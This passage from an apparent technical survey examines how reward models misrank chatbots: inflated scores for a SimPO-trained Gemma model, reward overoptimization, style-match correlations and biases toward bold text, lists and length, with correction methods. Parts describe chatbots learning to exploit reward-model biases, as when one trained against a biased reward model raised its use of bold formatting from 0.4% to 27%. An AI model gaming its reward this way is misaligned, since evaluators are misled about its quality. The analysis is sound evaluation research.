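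The 2026 accuracy figures do not show that newer reward models can correctly rank systems of similar quality. The comparison between Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and the length baseline showed that the less accurate of two judges can rank systems much better. Testing the newer models would require comparing their rankings of systems less than 100 points apart with a human ranking based on enough votes to establish the order.

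## Systems trained on reward-model preferences: the inflated score of Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO

A reward model may be biased towards a system because of how that system was trained. Developers can use a published reward model to pick the answers a new chatbot learns from, and similar reward models may later rank that chatbot. The best-documented example is Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, which three university researchers made from Google's 9-billion-parameter chatbot Gemma-2-9b-it. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *CHARM* that reward models score it above chatbots that people prefer.

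### Ninth on Arena, first on AlpacaEval

Zhu and colleagues had five public reward models score many systems' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, then compared each system's mean score with its Chatbot Arena rating. For all five reward models, scores rose with ratings, but a few systems scored far higher than their ratings would predict, most notably Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO.

AlpacaEval's own judge, GPT-4 Turbo, also overrated it, even with length control. Here are seven of the 24 systems whose ratings Zhu and colleagues list:

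| System | Arena rating | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1285 | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1272 | 50.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 1269 | 39.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1247 | 40.5% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO | 1216 | 72.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1201 | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1176 | 20.9% |

Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO is ninth of the 24 by Arena rating and first by AlpacaEval win rate. Its Arena rating implies that people would prefer it to GPT-4o about 40% of the time.

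Some LLM judges do not overrate Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO. Zhu and colleagues had six language models choose between its answers and those of the much stronger DeepSeek-V3 on 1,000 prompts. By a back-calculation from the published figures, the Arena ratings imply that it should win about 29% of the time. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, which was fine-tuned on preference pairs, gave it a win rate of 66%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gave it 21%.

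Zhu and colleagues note that the over-valued systems had all undergone preference optimisation, which is training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When they scored all 228 systems on AlpacaEval, many of the top 60 were small open models of this kind, mostly with around 7 billion parameters. They conclude that the reward models are biased towards a whole class of systems, probably because of shared training methods or data.

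That is plausible, but preference optimisation alone can't define the class. Meta and Anthropic also trained their chatbots on preferences, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct is not over-valued in the table above. Many of the 228 systems never entered Chatbot Arena, so we have no human ratings to show that their scores are too high.

### ArmoRM chose the training answers

To train Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, Meng, Xia and Chen (*SimPO*, 2024) took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and had Gemma-2-9b-it generate up to five answers to each. A reward model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring became the rejected answer, so the preferences in the training data came from ArmoRM.

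SimPO, the training method, then makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, its loss is

L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ ).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the chatbot assigns to an answer, |y| is the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words), β sets the scale, and γ is a margin like the one Meta used for Llama 2. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the chatbot's average log-probability in place of a reward score. ArmoRM's preferences still affect training through the choice of pairs, although the formula contains no reward model.

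SimPO training raised Gemma-2-9b-it's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 51.1% to 72.4%. A version that Meng and colleagues trained with Direct Preference Optimization on the same kind of ArmoRM-labelled data reached 67.8%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on SimPO's particular loss. The choice of reward model also mattered, since replacing PairRM, an earlier reward model, with ArmoRM raised the win rate of SimPO-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 44.7% to 53.7%.

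Length is unlikely to be the main cause. The average answer grew by 17%, from 1,571 to 1,833 characters, and the win rates above already include AlpacaEval's length correction.

Part of the improvement was real. Meng and colleagues submitted the chatbot to Chatbot Arena, where it ranked 25th in September 2024, while the original Gemma-2-9b-it ranked 36th. Its accuracy on a set of school-level math problems also held steady, moving from 87.4% to 88.0%. Meng and colleagues also released a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose AlpacaEval win rate rose from 26.0% to 53.7% but whose accuracy on the same problems fell from 78.5% to 57.4%. Training with a lower learning rate avoided nearly all of that loss and still gave a win rate of 44.6%.

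### Why selecting on a score inflates it

Suppose that a reward model's score for an answer has two parts:

score = quality + error.

Let the two parts be independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. Among 16 answers to a prompt, the highest score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of

1.77 × √2 ≈ 2.5.

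An answer can score highest because it is good or because a large error raises its score. Since quality and error vary equally, each contributes half of the gain on average. The selected answer therefore scores 2.5 higher than a typical one but is only about 1.25 better. With five answers, as in Meng and colleagues' training data, the gain is 1.64 in score and 0.82 in quality.

If a second reward model scores the selected answer, the inflation depends on whether it makes the same errors. Suppose its errors also have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of ρ with those of the first reward model. Its score for the best of 16 answers then rises on average by

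1.25 + ρ × 1.25.

With unrelated errors (ρ = 0), the second reward model gives the selected answer only the credit it deserves. With ρ = 0.5, the score rises by 1.87, and a third of that is undeserved. So a reward model can overrate a system that another reward model helped to train. (The same thing can happen when developers tune a translation system to one quality metric and evaluate it with another.)

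Random scoring errors matter less in training a chatbot than in picking a single answer, because the chatbot learns nothing from them that it can use on new prompts. But if ArmoRM regularly scores answers with some trait too high, that trait will be more common among the preferred answers, and the chatbot will learn to produce it. The errors that matter most for a trained system are therefore the ones tied to traits of its answers, and another reward model may well share them.

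### The experiment with a gold reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a reward model's scores can diverge from quality. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" reward model, as the standard of quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the highest-scoring of n answers, and checked the results with the gold model.

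At first both scores rose. With further optimisation the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score levelled off and then fell. For best-of-n selection, Gao and colleagues found that the change in gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The distance d measures how far selection has moved the distribution of answers from the original language model's. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 16 gives d = 1.35. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

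Gao and colleagues prove that if the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, selecting for a higher score would always raise expected quality, though by less than the score suggests. They conclude that some other kind of error must be involved in the fall. For a ranking, the fall is worse than inflation alone because it can reverse the order of two systems. The proxy would rank a chatbot trained well past the peak above a version at the peak, and the gold model would rank them the other way round.

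Larger proxies and more preference data both led to better gold scores. But the labels contained no noise, and the gold model was a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, so real human preferences may be harder to approximate.

Similar experiments have since used larger models and other training methods. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies built from models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They also proposed a new formula that accounts for the amount of preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in methods that, like SimPO, train without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4 as the standard, so the result may partly reflect GPT-4's own biases.

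Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO probably had not passed the peak. People preferred it to the original, and Meng and colleagues report that SimPO generally keeps divergence from the starting model low. Its score seems to reflect both a real improvement and inflation.

### The mismatch degree

Zhu and colleagues measure over-valuation with what they call the mismatch degree. They first convert the Arena ratings of two systems into an expected human win rate P for one of them. They then calculate P̂, the win rate according to the reward model, by averaging σ(score gap) over the prompts. The mismatch degree is

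MD = |P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P).

Suppose a system's rating is 100 Elo points below its opponent's. It should win

1 / (1 + 10^(100/400)) = 36%

of the time. If the reward model gives it 80%, the mismatch degree is

|0.80 − 0.36| / 0.64 = 0.69.

The denominator is the largest error possible for that pair, so the measure runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1.

The main test compared Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO with GPT-4o-mini, a pair for which the ratings imply a human win rate of 42%. The third column below converts each published mismatch degree back into a win rate, assuming that the reward model overrates Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO.

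| Reward model | Mismatch degree | Implied win rate for Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.639 | 79% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 0.554 | 74% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.528 | 73% |
| GRM-llama3-8B-distill | 0.508 | 71% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7b | 0.162 | 51% |

The assumption is necessary because the formula drops the sign. For example, DeepSeek-R1's mismatch degree of 0.104 in the comparison with DeepSeek-V3 came from underrating Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO. Gera and colleagues measured decisiveness, the tendency to exaggerate leads, which can also produce a mismatch. A reward model that gives a system 78% when people give it 70% has a mismatch degree of 0.11, although it may have no bias towards that system. But decisiveness cannot explain the high values in the table, because a decisive reward model without bias would lower the 42%, moving it further from 79%.

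BTRM-Qwen2-7b's low value could mean that it overrates Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO less, or only that the gaps between its scores are small. Averaging σ over small gaps gives a win rate near 50% whichever system the reward model favours, and the human figure is also close to 50%. Resistance to length bias doesn't explain the low value, because in Huang and colleagues' test BTRM-Qwen2-7b was about as easy to game with long answers as FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B.

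The best evidence that SimPO training caused the over-valuation comes from the original Gemma-2-9b-it. When Skywork-Reward compared it with GPT-4o-mini, the mismatch degree was only 0.155, against 0.639 for the SimPO version. The two Gemma models have the same size and pretraining, so neither size nor pretraining can explain the difference.

### Correcting the labels with an offset

To correct the over-valuation, Zhu and colleagues add a constant Δ to each of the over-valued system's scores, choosing Δ so that the reward model's win rate matches the one implied by Arena. If the score gap in the earlier example were 1.39 on every prompt, the system's win rate under the reward model would be 80%. A Δ of −1.96 would reduce every gap to −0.57 and the win rate to 36%. Real score gaps vary between prompts, so Zhu and colleagues find Δ numerically.

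This step is circular for ranking because it requires the human rating that the reward model was meant to predict. Zhu and colleagues used it to make better training data. They collected answers from both chatbots to 20,000 new prompts, relabelled the preferred answer in each pair using the adjusted scores, and trained the reward model further on these pairs. As a control, they did the same with unadjusted scores. They tested the reward models on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs with subtle differences in content and varied styles.

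| Reward model | Original accuracy | Control | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 69.9% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 67.7% | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 64.7% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| GRM-llama3-8B-distill | 67.9% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7b | 66.3% | 65.8% | 66.0% |

The average gain was 0.7 points over the original reward models and 0.6 over the control. For RM-Mistral-7B, the correction itself added nothing. The gains on ordinary chat were larger, especially for Skywork-Reward, which rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. Its mismatch degree on the pair used for the correction fell from 0.639 to 0.03, as expected, since the new labels were designed to reduce it.

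Two chatbots may be too narrow a basis for correcting a reward model, but Zhu and colleagues report two results in support of their correction. It also brought Skywork-Reward's win rates closer to Arena's for Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Mistral Large, neither of which was used to make the correction. And fitting offsets for four systems at once gave an RM-Bench accuracy of 71.6%, practically the same as with two. Both results are only for Skywork-Reward, the reward model that needed the most correction.

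A single offset is also the same for all prompts. When Zhu and colleagues sorted the prompts by type, Skywork-Reward's mismatch degree ranged from 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions, and using a separate offset for each type raised RM-Bench accuracy by another 0.9 points. But they compared the scores for every type with the same overall Arena rating. If people prefer Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO's answers to factual questions, some of the 0.89 mismatch is not an error.

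For every system, the method treats the Arena rating as the truth about answers that Arena's voters never saw. Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO may be better at AlpacaEval's instructions than at what Arena's visitors ask. Zhu and colleagues justify using AlpacaEval by its 98% rank correlation with Arena, but a correlation that high can still leave a large error on one system, and AlpacaEval ranks Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO first. Human votes on a few hundred of the AlpacaEval answers would show how much of the mismatch between its score and its Arena rating is real.

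Changes in the ratings matter less. By a later date the gap between the two chatbots had shrunk from 57 Elo points to 38, which raises the lower-rated chatbot's expected win rate only from 42% to 45%. More surprisingly, when Zhu and colleagues trained Skywork-Reward directly on about 55,000 real Arena votes, its mismatch degree fell only to 0.459 and its RM-Bench accuracy dropped to 60.4%. They suggest that the votes included too few battles with over-valued systems. The drop in accuracy shows that agreeing with Arena's voters and doing well on RM-Bench are different goals, so gains on RM-Bench are weak evidence of a better ranking.

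### What the five reward models may share with ArmoRM

ArmoRM was not one of the five reward models in the study, so none of them scored a chatbot trained on its own labels. Training on a reward model's labels is the most direct way for a system to resemble its judge, and there is strong evidence that it inflates scores. Gao and colleagues showed this with their proxies, and Anthropic had seen a reward model used in training give higher scores than one trained on the other half of the data. The link between Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO and the reward models that scored it must be less direct.

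One possible explanation is that ArmoRM and another reward model learned from the same comparisons and picked up the same errors. Zhu and colleagues do not compare the reward models' training data, but overlap is likely, since *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) lists a handful of public datasets, including UltraFeedback, as the common sources. Nobody has shown that overlap caused the inflation here, though. A direct test would be to train copies of one chatbot on labels from different reward models, some of which share training data, and then score every copy with every reward model.

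The inflated score could also come from a shared base model, the language model from which developers build a reward model. ArmoRM's name indicates that its base model is Llama 3, and three of the five reward models also come from the Llama family. All three overrate Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, but RM-Mistral-7B overrates it just as much, so the inflated score does not require a shared base model. BTRM-Qwen2-7b, from a third family, has a low mismatch degree, but one reward model is not enough to establish a pattern.

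Apart from sharing ArmoRM's errors, a reward model might also favour systems from its own family. That cannot be the reason here, because none of the five appears to come from Gemma. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of such favouritism from RewardBench 2, a newer test of reward models. Malik and colleagues, who created the test, found that reward models rank answers from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average. An average over many systems doesn't show how many places any one of them would move.

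If most reward models belonged to the same family, even a small bias towards systems from that family could matter. Ahrabian and colleagues found that about half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models. They also trained reward models from 40 base models and found that replacing Llama 3 with the best alternative of similar size improved accuracy by 3 to 14%. They did not test whether a reward model favours systems from its own family.

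### Resemblance in style

The remaining possibility is that a system's answers resemble the ones that the reward model learned to prefer, whoever wrote them. Fein and colleagues looked for signs of this in five reward models, four of them recent. They took 4,800 answers by 24 language models and calculated how probable each answer was according to ten other models. For each model m, they used the difference

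style match with m = log-probability per byte under m − median log-probability per byte under the other nine.

An answer has a high style match with a model if that model assigns it an unusually high likelihood compared with the other models. Subtracting the median likelihood across models removes the part that only reflects how ordinary the text is. The style match was then correlated with each reward model's scores.

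| Reward model | Correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's style | Correlation with its own base model's style |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| AllenAI's Llama-3.1-8B reward model | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.37 | −0.05 |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model | 0.18 | not tested |

All five reward models have their highest positive correlation with the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not the base model of any of them. The two larger Skywork models were trained by the same process from different base models, yet their correlations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's style are nearly the same, 0.19 and 0.17. This suggests that training data shapes a reward model's style preferences more than its base model does.

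The correlations are weak. Averaged over the ten styles, they are about 0.1 in size, which corresponds to 1% of the variation in the ranks of the scores. Even 0.37 corresponds to only 14%. Fein and colleagues also had no measure of quality to control for. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tends to assign high probability to good answers, a perfect reward model would show the same correlation. Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO was not among the ten models, so its over-valuation remains unexplained. For the plain Gemma-2-9b-it, the correlations ran from −0.23 to 0.05, which is consistent with the modest mismatch that Zhu and colleagues found for it.

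The style that reward models favour can change from one generation to the next, and length is an example. Fein and colleagues tested the same five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. They then repeated the test with wordier versions of the correct answers, which averaged 477 words instead of 171.

| Reward model | Chooses the correct answer, short form | Chooses the correct answer, long form |
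|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI's Llama-3.1-8B reward model | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The DeBERTa model picked the correct answer at about the rate of chance unless that answer was longer. The four newer models often scored a wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. At least on mathematics, a wordy but accurate system would gain from being scored by DeBERTa, the oldest of these reward models, and lose from being scored by the others.

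Fein and colleagues reduce the length effect inside the reward model. They average the model's internal state separately over wordy answers and short ones, and take the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. For each new answer, they remove that component from the internal state before the final layer computes the score. For AllenAI's reward model, accuracy on wordy correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while accuracy on short ones barely changed.

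Fein and colleagues also compared their method with Huang and colleagues' length correction, using 64 answers from one small language model to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. Over all the answers together, Huang and colleagues' method reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average size was 0.10 before that correction and 0.12 after it, while Fein and colleagues' method reduced it to 0.04. The result doesn't show which correction ranks different systems better, because all the answers came from a single system and Fein and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method. But it does support the earlier concern about fitting one length curve to all prompts together.

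## Formatting: lists, bold text and emoji in reward scores

Chatbots' answers differ in layout as well as length. Some chatbots write plain paragraphs, while others break nearly every answer into lists with key phrases in bold. They format the text with Markdown, a simple markup in which, for example, two asterisks on each side of a phrase make it bold. If reward models favour this layout, a system can rise in a ranking without improving the content of its answers.

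### Removing one pattern at a time

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured the preference for six patterns separately. For each pattern, they made 200 pairs by taking chatbot answers that contained it and writing a second version without it, changing nothing else. An evaluator that ignores the pattern should choose each version about half the time, give or take 7 percentage points for chance. The table shows how often each evaluator preferred the version with the pattern, with ties counted as half a win. An "affirmative" answer opens with a word such as "Sure".

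| Evaluator | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B (reward model) | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B (reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B (reward model) | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |
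| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B (compares two answers) | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 47.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B (compares two answers) | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B (chatbot used as a scorer) | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% | 58.0% | 21.0% |

(Zephyr's figure for lists is doubtful, because the detailed counts in the same paper imply 82%.)

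All three reward models strongly favour bold text but give lower scores to answers with exclamation marks, and two of them usually prefer the version without emoji. Using emoji would therefore help a chatbot judged by GPT-4 and hurt one judged by FsfairX. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several biases, was the hardest reward model to game by length. It has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists.

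These percentages show how often an evaluator prefers a pattern, which can differ greatly from how much the pattern raises its score. GPT-4 Turbo called 53% of the list pairs a tie and chose the list in 44.5%. A reward model almost never ties, so even a tiny bonus is enough to win the pair. The table is therefore weak evidence that any of the reward models is more biased than GPT-4.

The size of the bonus matters for a ranking. Suppose two systems write equally good answers, but one uses bold in 40% of them and the other never does. If the answers were otherwise identical, FsfairX would give the first system

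0.4 × 95.5% + 0.6 × 50% = 68%

of the wins. Real answers differ in many other ways, and the bonus decides only the comparisons in which the rest of the gap is smaller than the bonus. The actual advantage would be less than 18 points, perhaps much less.

### Formatting on the leaderboards

Zhang and colleagues measured human preferences by counting patterns in the preferred and rejected answers from about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, not by showing people these pairs. They did the same for about 170,000 of GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval.

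| Share of answers with the pattern | People: preferred | People: rejected | GPT-4: preferred | GPT-4: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| List | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Affirmative | 7.3% | 6.5% | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| Link | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

People chose answers with bold text and lists more often, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 favors them too, usually more strongly. The stronger preference is clear for bold text, but preferred answers are about 1.2 times as likely as rejected ones to contain a list, whether people or GPT-4 judge them. These counts don't show whether formatting caused the preferences, because the answers people preferred were also 20% longer than the ones they rejected, and better chatbots may use more formatting.

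Zhang and colleagues also report that the top models on AlpacaEval rely heavily on bold text, lists and exclamation marks, and that Google's Gemma models use more emoji than Llama or Mistral models do. They make a similar claim about MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that an LLM judge grades. But they publish no counts for individual systems, so readers can't check how closely formatting correlates with rank.

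Their training experiments give better evidence of how a system comes to use heavy formatting. They first removed every answer with bold text or lists from a set of preference data. A reward model trained on the remaining data chose the list version of an answer 51% of the time. Adding pairs in which the list version was preferred, which made up only 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. The same small addition for bold text raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. They then trained a chatbot against a reward model with both biases, relabelling its new answers during training. The share of its answers with bold text rose from 0.4% to 27%, and the share with lists rose from 27% to 56%. A reward model with similar biases would overrate such a chatbot, much as several overrated Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO.

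To see what happens to a ranking, Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that splits its score in two. During training, the sum of the two parts has to predict the preferences, while a penalty keeps one part uncorrelated with the amount of bold text and the number of list items. Only that part then serves as the score. The preference for bold fell from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with no loss of accuracy on RewardBench overall. (Deleting every pair with bold text or lists from the training data removed the biases too, but it threw away 57% of the pairs and cost about 6 points of accuracy.) Here is how the ordinary and corrected reward models ranked eight systems by their answers to AlpacaEval's prompts:

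| System | Ordinary reward model | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 1 | 2 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 2 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B-WPO | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6 | 8 |
| OpenPipe's mixture of GPT-4 Turbo agents | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 8 | 7 |

The correction changes the order of nine of the 28 pairs of systems. Every Llama system falls, and every Claude or GPT-4 system rises. Zhang and colleagues do not compare either ranking with human votes, but the uncorrected one is hard to believe because it puts an 8-billion-parameter Llama above GPT-4 Turbo. The correction reverses that pair but still leaves Llama-3-8B-WPO, a version with further preference training, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model, which is built on Llama, favours Llama systems.

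### RM-Bench: a correct plain answer against a wrong polished one

A more demanding test is whether formatting can make up for a mistake. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety, each with one right and one wrong answer. Each answer appears in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown, which gives nine comparisons between right and wrong answers per prompt. The right answer has the richer style in "easy" comparisons, the styles match in "normal" ones, and the wrong answer has the richer style in "hard" ones.

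Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best overall of nearly 40 reward models, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. The 46.6% is this one model's score, although the abstract describes it as an average of state-of-the-art models. Among the top 20, hard accuracy ranged from 33.1% to 69.4%, and 13 models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the highest hard accuracy but scored only 57.5% on easy comparisons, so it seems to favour the plainer answer slightly rather than ignore style.

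How much of this is due to Markdown? The paper gives all nine figures for FsfairX on general-knowledge questions:

| Style of the correct answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed, plain | Wrong answer detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Detailed, plain | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| Detailed, Markdown | 100% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

At least for FsfairX, the "style interference" in RM-Bench is mostly due to length. Expanding the wrong answer cuts accuracy by 80 points when the correct answer is concise, while adding Markdown to the wrong answer cuts it by 16 points when the correct answer is detailed and plain. Those 16 points aren't all due to Markdown, because the Markdown answers were also about 20% longer than the plain ones.

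Some later reward models do a little better on hard comparisons. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 60.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B. That figure weights every prompt equally. It would be 54.9% under RM-Bench's own ranking, which weights the four subject areas equally. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports 52.4% for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which it describes as the best reward model on RewardBench in December 2025. The first model is very small, and RewardBench is a different test, so neither figure establishes the best hard accuracy a reward model can now reach.

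Correcting for the bias gives another estimate of its size. When Huang and colleagues applied their length correction to Markdown instead, the accuracy of 33 reward models on RewardBench rose by 1.86 points on average. This gain is hard to interpret as a measure of the bias. Zhang and colleagues found that exactly one of the two answers contains a list in about 12% of RewardBench's safety pairs and in less than 5% of the pairs in each other category, so a preference for lists can cause few errors on the benchmark. In those safety pairs, the answer with the list is more often the wrong one, so any penalty on lists would raise accuracy there. Longer answers also tend to contain more Markdown, so part of the gain probably comes from correcting for length.

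### When is a preference for formatting an error?

RM-Bench comparisons are easy to judge because one response is wrong, however it is formatted. Most comparisons between good chatbots are less clear. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous of two solutions to a problem about a building's shadow, but switched to the other after they put parts of it in bold. They treat this as a failure, but both solutions reach the correct length of 148.51 metres, and a student might reasonably choose the one that is easier to read.

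In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o write pairs of answers to 100 Chatbot Arena questions, one with list formatting and one without, but otherwise as similar as possible. Three people and four reward models from the Skywork family judged each pair. The researchers made similar sets for length, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness.

The reward models preferred the structured version about 90% of the time, and so did people. The models disagreed with the human majority on only 12.6% of individual pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features tested. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. Annotators had also favored lists in the training data, choosing the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had one.

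The human figure may be somewhat too high. Participants were told to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" of the answers, which could have led them to give layout more weight than usual. Every question was also a single sentence, and a list may suit a short factual question better than a request for advice or an argument.

As with length, removing a preference that voters share can lower a reward model's agreement with their votes. Arena offers a second standard, called style control, which adds style to the Bradley-Terry fit:

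P(A beats B) = σ( s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ ).

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two systems. The four z values are the differences between their answers in length and in number of headers, bold passages and list items, and each γ measures how strongly voters reward that feature. Arena estimates the strengths and the γ values from the same votes, then ranks systems by strength alone. If two systems are equally strong but A's style adds 0.2 in this formula, A wins 55% of the votes. An ordinary fit gives A a lead of 35 Elo points, which style control removes.

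When LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Under Zhang and colleagues' corrected reward model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also rose but Llama-3.1-405B fell, so the two corrections don't always move a system in the same direction.

Formatting can help the reader, which is a reason to let it count in the ranking. Numbered steps are easier to follow than a paragraph, and using them when they help is a useful skill. Correcting for formatting, like correcting for length, can also remove some of the quality that tends to come with it.

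On the other hand, formatting is easy to change. A user can ask for a list, and a developer can request lists throughout in the system prompt, but neither can make a system produce a correct proof that way. Zhang and colleagues add that even a preference people really hold can do harm in training, because adding formatting is easier for a chatbot than improving its content. This seems the stronger argument if the ranking is meant to compare what systems know and can work out. For someone choosing a chatbot to use as it is, the ordinary votes are more relevant.

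### What the corrections remove, and what they cost

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases with further training. They took rejected answers from the reward models' training data, rewrote them to add a biased feature, and trained the models to prefer the original good answer. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. The reward models had favored lists about as much as people did, and the training made them favor lists too little.

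Two methods from 2026 avoid retraining. Shinoda and colleagues' method, CIRM, looks inside the reward model for neurons whose activity rises or falls with a feature such as the number of bold passages. When the reward model scores an answer, CIRM replaces the activity of those neurons with a typical value, so that they no longer respond to the feature. It covers length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt, but not lists. Shinoda and colleagues tested it on two reward models and compared it with Huang and colleagues' length correction. A reward model that ignored style would have the same accuracy in all three of RM-Bench's settings:

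| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-gemma2-2B | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM-gemma2-2B | CIRM | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| GRM-gemma2-2B | Length correction | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
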